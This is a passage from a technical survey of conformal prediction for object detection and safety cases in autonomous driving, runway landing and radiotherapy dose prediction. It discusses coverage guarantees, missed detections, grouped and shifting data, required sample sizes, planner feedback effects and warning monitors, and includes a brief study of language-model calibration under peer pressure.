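The correction can't explain all of the excess coverage. The pretrained DETR reached 99% even with the maximum score, for which the theorem puts average coverage barely above 90%. A small number of detected signals would make large deviations more likely. It may also matter that the theorem assumes boxes are exchangeable, whereas the study split the data by image, and one image can contain several boxes.

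### Signals that the detector missed

All these figures leave out signals the detector missed. If a detector finds 60% of the signals and 92% of those lie entirely inside their enlarged boxes, only about 55% of all signals are inside a box. An assessor who reads "92% coverage" could easily overlook this.

The restriction even makes weak detectors look good, because a detector that reports only the easy signals has small errors and therefore small margins. The table lists average precision, a standard measure of detection quality that also penalises missed objects, and the enlargement, which is the average factor by which a fixed margin in pixels lengthens the sides of the boxes.

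| Detector | Average precision | Detected signals: coverage, enlargement | Whole images, 75% rule: enlargement | Whole images, share of missed signals: enlargement | Whole images, share of missed pixels: enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 0.23 | 93%, 1.35 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| DETR, pretrained | 0.29 | 99%, 1.81 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
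| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 0.45 | 92%, 1.53 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| YOLOv5m, further trained | 0.36 | 94%, 1.33 | 26.0 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| DETR, further trained | 0.42 | 95%, 1.61 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The further-trained YOLOv5m needs the smallest margins for detected signals, but when the unit is a whole image, its margins are by far the largest among the three detectors that can reach the target.

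The last three columns require no matching. Under the 75% rule, which comes from the pedestrian paper, an image counts as covered if at least 75% of its true boxes lie entirely within the enlarged boxes, and 90% of images must be covered. The other two columns use conformal risk control. One bounds the average share of signals not fully covered, and the other bounds the average share of signal area outside the boxes.

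For the two detectors marked "impossible", no margin is large enough. If a detector reports nothing in an image that contains a signal, there is no box to enlarge, so the loss is 1 at every margin. With 1,914 calibration images and α = 0.1, the total loss can be at most 190.5. Each of these detectors therefore reported no signal in at least 191 images that contained one.

The other margins are finite, but some are unusable. At a factor of 26, a signal of 20 by 40 pixels gets a region of 520 by 1,040 pixels, while the whole image is 1,280 by 720. The margins get this large because a missed signal counts as covered once the enlarged box of some other object reaches it. The planner then receives a region that contains the missed signal but does not show where it is. Andéol and colleagues also note that the margin can jump when the target is tightened slightly, because the boxes may then have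 to reach one more distant signal.

The softer losses give much smaller boxes but a weaker guarantee. With the pixel loss, DiffusionDet's boxes grow only by a factor of 1.6, but up to 10% of the signal area may be missing on average. Images without signals also lower that average because they count as zero loss in the study.

The observed losses were between 9% and 12%, close to the target. The further-trained DETR covered 87% of images under the 75% rule, about two standard deviations below the target for a split of this size. Chance is a plausible explanation, particularly since this was one of several results.

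Andéol and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction cannot replace careful training of the detector, and they think it is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risk levels alone.

### Calibrating the confidence threshold as well

The railway study fixed the confidence threshold at 0.3 before calibration, so "impossible" applies only to that threshold. Detectors generate many more candidate boxes than they report, and a lower threshold would have recovered some of the missed signals. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrates the threshold too. Its method first sets the threshold to limit the loss from missing objects, then sets a margin and a rule for the set of labels for the remaining boxes.

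The order of the steps matters because a lower confidence threshold lets in uncertain boxes with larger errors, which then need larger margins. The original conformal risk control sets only one parameter. Andéol and colleagues extend its guarantee to the two steps in sequence without a second calibration set, assuming independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee held in their large benchmark, which also shows the trade-offs between the settings.

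This strengthens a safety case because the claim now includes objects that the detector might have dropped. The method still can't produce a box for a pedestrian who appears in none of the candidates. A low confidence threshold also causes more false alarms, and a vehicle may brake for them.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing*, Seferis, Burton and colleagues (2023) also include missed objects, along with positions, labels and detection in videos. They examine what happens as the permitted error rate is lowered to approach high safety levels. Many other methods are still limited to detected objects, and Mukama lists this as a limitation of the copula method.

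### Boxes for objects with the wrong label

On a road, the typical error depends on the kind of object, so a developer may want separate margins for people, cars and buses. But during operation the vehicle has to choose the margin by the detector's label. If the detector mistakes a bus for a car, the bus gets the car's margin, which may be too small.

In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), Timans, Straehle and colleagues solve this in two steps. They first calibrate a set of labels so that, for each class, it contains the true label with 99% probability. They then use the largest margin among the labels in this set. If the set is {car, bus} and their left margins are 12 and 30 pixels, they use 30.

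With an error level of 0.01 for the labels and 0.1 for the boxes, they multiply the two coverages and get 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%. This assumes that the two kinds of miss are independent, which is doubtful because their own results show that wrongly labelled objects also have more uncertain positions. Without that assumption, coverage is still at least 89%, because the two miss rates add up to at most 11%.

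They tested the method on COCO, which contains everyday photographs, and on Cityscapes and BDD100k, which contain driving images. Boxes chosen with the two-step method reached the target on all three datasets, with an average of at most four labels per set. The boxes tended to exceed the target, presumably because always taking the largest margin is cautious. Using only the detector's top label gave smaller boxes, but that label was wrong too often to meet the label target.

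A comparison on COCO shows what calibration adds. Timans and colleagues measured how often the interval for each side of a box contained the true position, for all four sides together, with a target of 90%:

| Method | Coverage | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of five separately trained detectors | 21% | 12 pixels |
| Detector that estimates its own position error | 8% | 7 pixels |
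| Conformal intervals, four different detectors | 88–89% | 42–62 pixels |

The intervals from the two uncalibrated methods are far too narrow, which makes the methods look more precise than they are. The conformal intervals have nearly the same coverage for all four detectors and are narrower for the better ones.

On BDD100k, fixed margins reached the target coverage for each class but covered large objects much less often, because the errors for a large box are larger in pixels. In a driving image, large boxes often belong to the nearest road users, so the misses would concentrate where the vehicle has the least time to react. Scaling the margins by the disagreement between several detectors made coverage more even across sizes but somewhat widened the intervals on average. No theorem guarantees this improvement, since the calibration is per class and not per size.

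Timans and colleagues count only objects that the detector found with an overlap of at least 0.5. They suggest that the outer edge of the interval can help certify collision avoidance, but this would apply only to collisions with detected objects, for the reasons that the railway signals illustrate.

### Runways and a stricter measure of precision

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), several of them working at Airbus, studied a camera system for landing aircraft. The system detects the runway and crops the image around it. A second model then finds the runway's corners in the crop, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from them. This calculation becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible in the crop, and the corners are located less precisely if the crop is too large.

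Mean average precision, the usual measure for detectors, normally counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, even if the box cuts off the end of the runway. The study therefore introduces a conformal mean average precision, which also requires the box to contain the entire runway.

The researchers trained two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on synthetic images and tested them on a mixture of synthetic and real ones. They used an error level of 0.3 and the Bonferroni correction.

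| Detector and margin | Mean average precision | Conformal mean average precision | Coverage | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | 96.9% | 0.8% | | |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 92.7% | 56.9% | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 96.2% | 55.8% | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, none | 98.1% | 1.3% | | |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 95.1% | 55.8% | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 96.7% | 52.7% | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

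Without margins, two almost perfect detectors nearly always cut off part of the runway, though usually a small part. If the requirement is relaxed to containing between 80% and 100% of the runway, the scores without margins, averaged over that range, rise to 47% and 52%. Margins of about ten pixels then raise both above 80%.

The new measure is useful to an assessor because it penalises both boxes that fail to cover the object and boxes that are much too large. A box that fills the image would score well on coverage alone, but it fails the overlap test. This effect appeared on a small scale in the study, where some enlarged boxes fell below an overlap of 0.5 and changed from correct detections to errors.

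The error level is the weak point. At α = 0.3, the guarantee allows the system to cut off three runways in ten, and in the tests it cut off about one in four. Zouzou and colleagues note that a lower α would increase coverage but also enlarge the boxes, making the corners harder to locate precisely. They do not report how far α can be lowered before the loss of precision outweighs the gain in coverage. The coverage figures also combine real and synthetic images, so coverage on real images alone could be lower. Each image contains exactly one annotated runway, which makes the task easier than detecting pedestrians in a street.

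### Images from another collection

None of these detection tests measured the miss rate on images from a source that was not used for calibration. Kasa and Taylor (2023) report such a test for classifiers in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures*. They calibrated for 90% coverage and then tested on versions of ImageNet with different kinds of images. Coverage fell below the target across many conformal methods and families of neural networks, so choosing a better network or score did not solve the problem. They also found that when some classes are much rarer than others, many individual classes miss the target.

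A test on shuffled images from one collection can't reveal a loss of coverage on new kinds of images, however large the collection is. Andéol and colleagues describe the split of their railway data by numbers of images and not by lines, so images from the same line probably ended up in both the calibration and the test data. To measure how the detector performs on a new line, a developer would have to hold back entire lines. The data cover 41 lines, so such a test would have at most 41 independent units rather than 3,414.

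## Recorded driving data as a test of exchangeability

Researchers can make recorded images exchangeable by shuffling them, but a vehicle in use receives images in the order it encounters the scenes. The coverage theorem applies to that vehicle only if the next image is exchangeable with the calibration images, which a developer cannot verify in advance. Recorded data can still show what happens to a guarantee when the weather, the distance or the sensor changes, and how many independent recordings a safety claim needs.

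### How driving data break the condition

Successive frames show the same objects. In nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, annotated frames are half a second apart. A car waiting at a traffic light appears in many of them at nearly the same place, so its nonconformity scores are similar.

In the extreme case, all frames of a drive have the same score. If a developer calibrates on 100 frames from each of ten such drives at an error level of 0.05, the rank formula picks the 951st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which belongs to the drive with the largest score. The score of a frame from an eleventh drive exceeds this threshold with probability 1/11, so average coverage is 91% instead of 95%, and coverage within any one drive is either 0 or 100%. A test on other frames from the same ten drives would find no misses.

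Recording campaigns also over-represent some places and weather. Of the 6,019 annotated validation frames in nuScenes, 602 show night scenes and 968 show rain by day, whereas a taxi fleet may do half its driving after dark. To measure how much such differences matter, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used conformal risk control to set a camera detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss on average at most 20% of the objects in an image. On DAWN, a set of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all four conditions gave a miss rate of 25% in fog. On the driving images of BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days gave miss rates between 28% and 36% at night.

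Sensors and software change too. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists sensor changes among its limitations, along with weather and lighting. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, adds hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave. A software update alters the scores even if the road stays the same. The developer can then compute a new threshold by running the new network on the old calibration images, as long as nobody has used those images to train or choose the new version. If the camera changes, the developer needs to collect new calibration images.

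### Frames, drives and vehicles

A conformal guarantee applies to whatever unit the developer treats as exchangeable, such as a frame, a drive or a vehicle. This choice determines what the guarantee means and how many examples the developer has. The nuScenes validation data contain 6,019 annotated frames from 150 scenes, each a continuous recording of about 20 seconds. The lowest error level with a finite threshold is therefore 0.017% with frames as the unit and 0.66% with scenes. Some differences arise only between vehicles, such as the exact angle of a camera in its mount. A developer who records with three vehicles has only three examples of such differences, too few for a finite threshold at any error level below 25%.

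Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, adapt split conformal prediction to grouped data. They assume that the groups are exchangeable with each other and that the observations within each group are exchangeable too. Each of the K calibration groups gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), which its observations share equally. The threshold is the smallest score for which the observations up to that score have a total weight of at least 1 − α. For an observation from a new group,

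1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 2/(K + 1),

where the upper bound requires that no two scores are equal. The number of observations per group appears in neither bound. In the example with ten drives, all 1,000 frames together have a weight of 10/11, or 91%, so no finite threshold can guarantee 95%. The frames of a real drive follow each other in time and are not exchangeable, but the result still holds for a frame picked at random from the new drive.

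A simpler method, which Lee and colleagues credit to Dunn and colleagues, calibrates on one randomly chosen observation from each group. In a simulation with ten calibration groups of two observations and a target of 80%, this method covered 81.8% on average and the weighted method 85.5%. Averaging the groups without a correction for the new one covered only 76.6%. With 50 groups of five, all three were within 1.5 percentage points of the target. The simpler method discards data, so its coverage varied more between calibration sets, by a factor of 1.4 in the smaller simulation and 1.8 in the larger one.

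*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that Dunn and colleagues also studied prediction for a new observation from a group already in the data. For a vehicle, that would be another frame from a drive the developer has already recorded. A test on shuffled frames mostly measures performance on this easier task.

### A comparison from radiotherapy

The weighted method still guarantees coverage for a share of frames, averaged over drives. A claim about complete drives requires a single score for each drive, which makes the calibration set much smaller. The same reduction occurs in a study of cancer treatment. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) predict the radiation dose that a treatment plan would deliver to each voxel, a small cube of tissue, in patients with head and neck cancer. The grid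 for one patient has about two million voxels, but the calibration set has only 50 examples, one per patient, because patients are plausibly exchangeable while neighbouring voxels in the same body are not.

Brodeur and colleagues compared two ways to reduce a patient's errors to one score. Using the largest error over all voxels gives intervals that contain the true dose everywhere in the body for 90% of patients. Using the 90% quantile of the errors gives intervals that contain the true dose in at least 90% of the voxels for 90% of patients. They split 100 patients into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and repeated this 25 times.

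| Score for each patient | Patients who met the criterion | Typical interval width: organs at risk, tumour region, rest of body |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 91% | 56, 46, 44 Gy |
| 90% quantile of the errors | 90% | 18, 18, 18 Gy |
| 90% quantile, calibrated separately for each region | 90–91% | 15, 9, 19 Gy |

Intervals of 56 Gy are almost useless when doses range from 0 to 80 Gy and the network's average error is only 2.5 Gy, even though they carry the strongest guarantee. One badly predicted voxel determines a patient's score and widens the intervals throughout the body.

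Developers of driving systems have the same choice between scoring a drive by its largest error and scoring it by the 90% quantile of its frame errors. The largest error gives a guarantee that covers complete runs, which a bound on unsafe runs requires, but the score then depends on the single worst frame. The quantile gives smaller prediction sets but allows misses in a tenth of the frames. In a six-minute drive, those misses could be consecutive and last 36 seconds.

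### A threshold that moves to another condition

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a guarantee obtained in one driving condition holds in another. Their system finds cars in lidar data, the points that a laser scanner measures around a vehicle. They wanted to limit wrong detections, which can make a vehicle brake for an object that does not exist.

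The detector combines four networks of the same design, PointPillars, which started their training from different random values. It merges their boxes into one detection if at least three of the networks contribute a box. Two indicators measure its uncertainty:

- The spatial indicator is one minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes.
- The existence indicator is one minus the networks' average confidence, where a network without a box counts as zero.

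The system rejects every detection whose indicator exceeds a threshold. The error share is the proportion of accepted detections in a frame that are wrong, averaged over frames. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero.

Patel and Jung selected each threshold with Learn then Test, which keeps the error rate below a limit with 95% probability if the data are independent draws from one condition. They then used the same threshold in another condition and computed a 95% confidence interval for the error rate there. They call the target applicable if the whole interval lies at or below the limit, and not applicable if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

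Patel and Jung transferred each threshold in one direction or the other between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, or between nuScenes and KITTI, an older public dataset from Germany. Switching datasets also changes the detector, because each dataset has its own trained networks. Before computing any outcome, they fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and two looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. No threshold passed the selection at 0.1% or 0.01%. The three remaining limits, eight transfers between conditions, two indicators and five random splits of the data give 240 outcomes.

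Using the test, Patel and Jung decided 168 of the 240 outcomes when they counted every frame as independent, but only 5 when they split the data by recorded sequence and counted each sequence as one unit. All five were on nuScenes at the 10% limit, and the target was applicable in each.

### Why 150 scenes are too few

At a limit of 1%, selecting a threshold with the zero-failure bound requires 299 independent units without a wrong accepted detection. Testing the threshold requires another 368, because the test allows only half the error probability on each side. Of the 150 scenes in the nuScenes validation data, 68 were available for selection and 67 for testing. Each part had only 9 to 12 rain scenes. KITTI has 45 validation drives, which left about 20 for each part. Even a limit of 10% requires 29 units for selection and 36 for testing, so there were too few rain scenes and too few KITTI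 drives for any of the limits.

The required 667 scenes of 20 seconds add up to less than four hours of driving, but recording them all in one afternoon would not be enough. Scenes from one continuous recording share the vehicle, the day and the weather, so they are not independent. Patel and Jung point out that some of the 150 scenes already share these conditions, so the number of independent units may be even lower than the number of sequences.

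The effective sample size may also be higher than the number of scenes, since frames from the same scene are not identical. As a rough guide, survey statisticians divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations per group and r is the correlation between two of them. The 67 test scenes contain about 40 frames each, or 2,680 frames. These are equivalent to about 550 independent frames if the correlation is 0.1, and about 130 if it is 0.5. The 368 units needed to test at the 1% limit lie between these figures. Patel and Jung leave measuring this dependence to future work, so for now a safety case has to use the sequence as its unit.

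### Results with frames as the unit

The frame counts overstate the evidence, but they indicate where a transfer is likely to fail. At the 1% limit, the target was not applicable on all five splits only when the threshold for the spatial indicator moved from nuScenes to KITTI. Two changes of distance also failed, one on one split and the other on three. At the 10% limit, transfers to far distance and to rain failed on at least four splits for at least one indicator, while transfers to near distance and to clear weather succeeded on all five.

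Frames from one scene could end up in both the selection and the test data, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each sequence assigned entirely to one or the other, still counting frames. Every transfer that had failed on at least four splits did so again. Splitting frames at random can also make a method look more reliable than it is. On nuScenes, thresholds used in their own condition failed in none of 112 outcomes with the random split and in 5 of 113 with the split by sequence.

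The rain result is a reason for caution about a common measure of detector quality, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table shows how AUROC changed in four transfers that exceeded a limit, along with the share of wrong detections before any rejection.

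| Change (indicator) | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI (spatial) | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes (spatial) | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes (existence) | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI (spatial) | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the AUROC did not get worse, but the error share averaged over frames rose from 0.09 to 0.17 with a threshold selected at the exploratory 10% limit. This can happen when a larger share of all detections is wrong. Suppose the threshold accepts 50% of correct detections and 14% of wrong ones in any weather. If the share of wrong detections rises from 33% to 42%, their share among accepted detections rises from 12% to 17%. Patel and Jung measured this same increase when they pooled the accepted detections of all frames. The average over frames rose more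 steeply, so the wrong detections must also have been spread differently over the frames in rain.

From nuScenes to KITTI, the guarantee failed even though the AUROC improved. The networks agreed more closely on KITTI, where the median spatial indicator of correct detections was 0.12, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. A threshold set on nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. An assessor can conclude from a stable AUROC across conditions that the ranking still works, but must check the threshold separately.

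### Meeting the limit by rejecting cars

Some thresholds met the 1% limit after a transfer, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. For the spatial indicator moved from KITTI to nuScenes, the share was close to zero. Almost no frame then contains an accepted detection, and a frame without one counts as free of errors, so a detector that reports nothing would pass this test. Thresholds selected in the condition of use kept little more, with a median of at most 33%, so the detectors and indicators are the main weakness.

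When a correct detection is rejected, the planner receives no information about that car. Patel and Jung therefore recommend setting a second target for missed objects and testing it separately in each condition. Strict limits cause almost all detections to be rejected here, whereas in the image tests they made the prediction sets too large.

The measured values depend heavily on these detectors. Patel and Jung tested one network design and one class of object. After the vote among the four networks, the detections matched 86% of the annotated cars on KITTI but only 40% on nuScenes, where the networks had completed about half of their planned training. A stronger detector might keep far more correct detections at the same limit.

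The labels are another source of doubt. A detection in roughly the right place still counts as wrong if its box overlaps the annotated car by less than 0.5. So does a correct box around a car that the annotators overlooked. On KITTI, one threshold accepted 1,536 wrong detections that lay inside the camera image and overlapped hardly any annotated object, and nobody has checked how many of them are real cars. The rain label is based on the word "rain" in a scene's description, which could mean a downpour or just a wet road. Only 24 daytime scenes have this label, and they also differ from the clear scenes in location and traffic. The study therefore shows that the error share was higher in those scenes, but not that the rain caused it.

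None of this weakens the argument about sample size, which depends only on the limit, the confidence and the number of independent units.

### Estimates for each condition

A developer who knows that performance varies with the weather can estimate it for each kind of weather and combine the results. Salay and colleagues build this step into their safety case with the law of total probability:

P(misperception) = P(misperception | condition 1) × P(condition 1) + P(misperception | condition 2) × P(condition 2) + …

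Each case must fall under exactly one condition. Patel and Jung measured error rates of 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. At those rates, the overall error rate is 10.4% if 18% of frames show rain, as in the daylight data of nuScenes, and 13% if half do. Reweighting the calibration data also corrects for a known change in the mix of conditions, but with separate estimates the assessor can see which condition causes the problem.

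Salay and colleagues used a PointPillars detector on KITTI in their case study and considered a vehicle that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. They concluded from a simulation and a physical model that the approach becomes dangerous only if the detector misses the car in at least 14 of up to 55 frames. They treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 m as a separate, crowded condition.

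| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on dangerous misses per approach | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Largest plausible share of approaches | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The bounds, weighted by the last row, add up to 0.01% of approaches, and crowded scenes account for almost 90% of that. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, but the bound is high there because it is based on only 67 frames. The developer could lower it by recording more crowded scenes, without changing the detector.

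The calculation assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If all frames of an approach succeeded or failed together, the bound would be about 7% instead of 0.01%, so assuming independence can make a system look much safer than the data support.

After retraining the network, the developer needs to re-estimate only the miss rates per frame. The conditions, their frequencies and the test recordings stay the same, so this kind of argument is practical for software that changes often.

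Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, extend the idea to evidence that arrives during operation. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a running count of successes and failures for each. The estimate for a situation is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which pulls it towards 50% when data are scarce. They tested a camera detector on BDD100K and counted how many of the people in the images it found:

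| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

The pooled figure looks precise but hides the failure in fog. The detector found only 5 of the 22 people in fog, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of about 8% to 45%. This interval is wide, but it excludes the pooled figure. It assumes that the 22 outcomes are independent, which is doubtful if several of the people appear in the same image. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing.

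The imaginary observations affect the estimate most in rare conditions, where an assessor most needs real evidence. BDD100K's validation images contain one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, yet the method estimates that the detector would find 33% of such trucks. Herd and colleagues report this estimate with a high uncertainty and treat it as a reason to run more tests. A safety case should record that there is no evidence yet for that situation. The method also never discards old counts, so successes from before a sensor began to drift continue to support the estimate afterwards.

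Ten properties with three values each define 59,049 situations. A 1% limit requires 299 failure-free drives in each situation, or more than 17 million drives in total. Developers therefore have to limit themselves to the few conditions that change the detector's performance most, and accept averages over the rest.

Separate calibration can also produce many false alarms. With one threshold for each kind of weather, the detector that Taylor and colleagues tested missed fewer than 20% of objects in all four DAWN conditions, but it raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K at night, it raised 43 to 117 per image, too many for any planner to act on. No threshold could have met a much stricter limit on missed objects, because the detector missed 11% to 18% of objects even at its lowest confidence setting. The developer would also need a weather estimator to choose the threshold, and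 the camera-based estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

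## Closed-loop trials and monitoring in operation

On the road, a planner's response to its prediction sets affects which scenes the vehicle meets next and how the people in them behave. Scores from recordings may therefore not be exchangeable with scores in operation, even if the streets, weather and camera stay the same. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift because it comes from a change in the system's own controller.

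### How a planner changes its own data

One effect is that some scenes become more common. In the earlier example with equal numbers of near and far pedestrians, a fixed margin of 1.6 m covered all the near ones and 80% of the far ones. If the planner responds to the wide margin by keeping its distance, and 80% of the pedestrians it meets are now far away, coverage falls from 90% to 84%. The detector is as accurate as before at any given distance, so separate thresholds for near and far pedestrians would keep their coverage. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) takes a similar approach, dividing the possible states into regions and calculating an error bound for each, with an allowance for changes within the region.

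Separate thresholds don't help if pedestrians react to the vehicle. Suppose a planner keeps a margin of r metres around a pedestrian's predicted path, and 90% coverage requires a margin of 1.6 − 0.5r, because pedestrians swerve more when a car passes closer. Trial runs with a cautious margin of 2 m give a calibrated margin of 0.6 m. But once the planner uses 0.6 m, 90% coverage requires 1.3 m. Repeated recalibration gives margins of 1.3 m, 0.95 m, 1.125 m and so on. These settle near 1.07 m, but until then every second margin is too small for 90% coverage. If pedestrians reacted more than twice as strongly, the margins would never settle.

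*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adds an allowance for the largest reaction that the planned change could cause. In the example, suppose the developer knows that the required margin changes by at most 1 m for each metre of change in the planner's margin. After the trial runs at 2 m, the next margin r must satisfy r ≥ 0.6 + (2 − r), which gives 1.3 m, and the one after that is 1.125 m. The margins approach the same limit as before, but each is large enough when the planner uses it.

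Each update needs new runs under the current planner. The theorem uses Vovk's square-root formula, so an error level of 0.1 and 95% confidence require at least 150 runs per update. The developer must also start with a margin known to be safe and have a limit on how strongly people react. That limit is the weak point in a safety case, since a finite number of runs can't rule out a pedestrian who suddenly turns back. Other approaches don't need the limit but have weaker guarantees. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simple repeated calibration is proven to make the data distribution eventually settle, under a condition on the strength of the reactions, but it doesn't guarantee coverage after each update.

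### Calibration over complete runs

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey methods that treat a complete run as one calibration example. For a predicted path with T future positions, the score is

s = max over t of aₜ × (distance between true and predicted position at time t).

The prediction set for time t is a disc of radius q/aₜ, where q is the usual threshold. Predictions further ahead have larger errors, so the developer uses separate runs to choose weights aₜ that put the errors on a common scale. Without the weights, the error at the last position would determine the radius of every disc. With probability at least 1 − α, no true position falls outside its disc, so a planner that avoids every disc avoids the pedestrian. This requires that such a plan always exists, and the survey describes ensuring that as an open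 problem for planners that keep updating their predictions.

In a simulation with pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues predicted 20 positions over 2.5 seconds at an error level of 0.05, using 596 calibration runs. Calibrating each position separately with a Bonferroni correction covered 99.4% of complete paths. Calibrating a single score for the whole path covered 94.6%, slightly below the 95% target, with smaller prediction discs. The single score also requires at least 19 calibration runs, compared with 399 for the Bonferroni method.

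This method accounts for the dependence between successive positions, but its proof assumes that pedestrians ignore the vehicle. Lindemann and colleagues expect little loss of coverage when the vehicle keeps cautious margins, because people then have less reason to react. They give no measurement to support this.

A developer can account for reactions by fixing the controller, then calibrating on runs of the whole system. In the survey's example, a neural network controls a simulated cart that balances a pole. The pole must stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 4.5 units of its starting area for 228 time steps. Each run's score is its smallest remaining distance to either limit. With 100 calibration runs and an error level of 0.05, the calibrated lower bound on this distance averaged 0.113, so the pole should stay within about 0.087 radians, or 5 degrees, of upright. Over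 500 repetitions, the bound held for 95.0% of new runs.

The calibration runs already include reactions, so no assumption about them is necessary here. But the result applies only to the controller used in those runs and to similar starting conditions, so each controller update requires new runs.

Perception causes a further difficulty because the controller determines where the camera goes and therefore which images it captures. The survey describes a method that calibrates the position estimate separately at every point of a grid of states, then adds a margin for states between grid points, based on how fast the image and the estimate can change. The resulting bound holds at any state, however the controller reached it. However, the grid can be very large. Six numbers describe the position and attitude of a landing aircraft, and ten values for each give a million grid points. At an error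 level of 0.05, each point needs at least 19 images.

### Language models and their peers

Coverage can fall when a system calibrated alone meets other agents. Hu and Su (2026) show this with language models in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*. They calibrated four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions for 90% coverage, then tested them on questions from the same collections, adding six invented messages in which peers all gave the same wrong answer.

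Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or were all correct. The drop also varied by model. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under unanimous wrong answers was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, but still 90% for Gemma-2-9B.

Weighting the calibration questions can't restore coverage, because the change is in the probabilities the models give to the same answers. Calibrating on answers given under peer pressure brought coverage back to 90.0%. For a predictor that averages the four models, this increased the average prediction set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A rule that acts only on single-answer sets could then act on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models were calibrated and tested alone.

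The invented peers did not respond to the models, so the experiment measures only the peers' effect on the models. The corresponding test for a vehicle would calibrate on recordings of human drivers, then measure coverage with the planner in control.

### Warning systems on recorded data

Some developers leave the planner unchanged and add a monitor that raises an alert before a situation becomes unsafe. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, bound the share of unsafe situations that occur without an alert. Their driver warning system predicts how close other road users will come. Calibration uses only the distances it predicted in situations that did become unsafe. The system then raises an alert whenever a new predicted distance is below a high quantile of those distances. With M unsafe calibration situations and a nominal error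 level of ε, it misses at most a share ε + 1/(M + 1) of unsafe situations.

Safe situations are not used to set the threshold, so developers can deliberately collect unsafe ones without affecting the guarantee. Too few unsafe examples lead to false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning system using only the ranking of the predictions has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (M + 1)ε, where M is the number of unsafe examples and ε is now the guaranteed miss rate. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% limit on misses, such a system raises an alert in at least half of all safe situations.

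The evaluation used recorded driving from nuScenes and a Lyft dataset, with one trajectory from each scene. This provided about 50 to 70 unsafe situations for calibration. Averaged over 100 random splits, the miss rates stayed within the bound, and false alarms on nuScenes were well below 1% of safe situations. A situation counted as unsafe when a weighted distance to another road user fell below a chosen value, so the bound applies to close encounters, most of which would not end in a collision.

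Luo and colleagues describe the variation between splits as very low. On the Lyft data, however, the variance of 0.0014 at an error level of 0.06 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so individual splits could easily have had miss rates of 2% or 10%. With so few unsafe situations, even independent misses would cause a spread of about this size.

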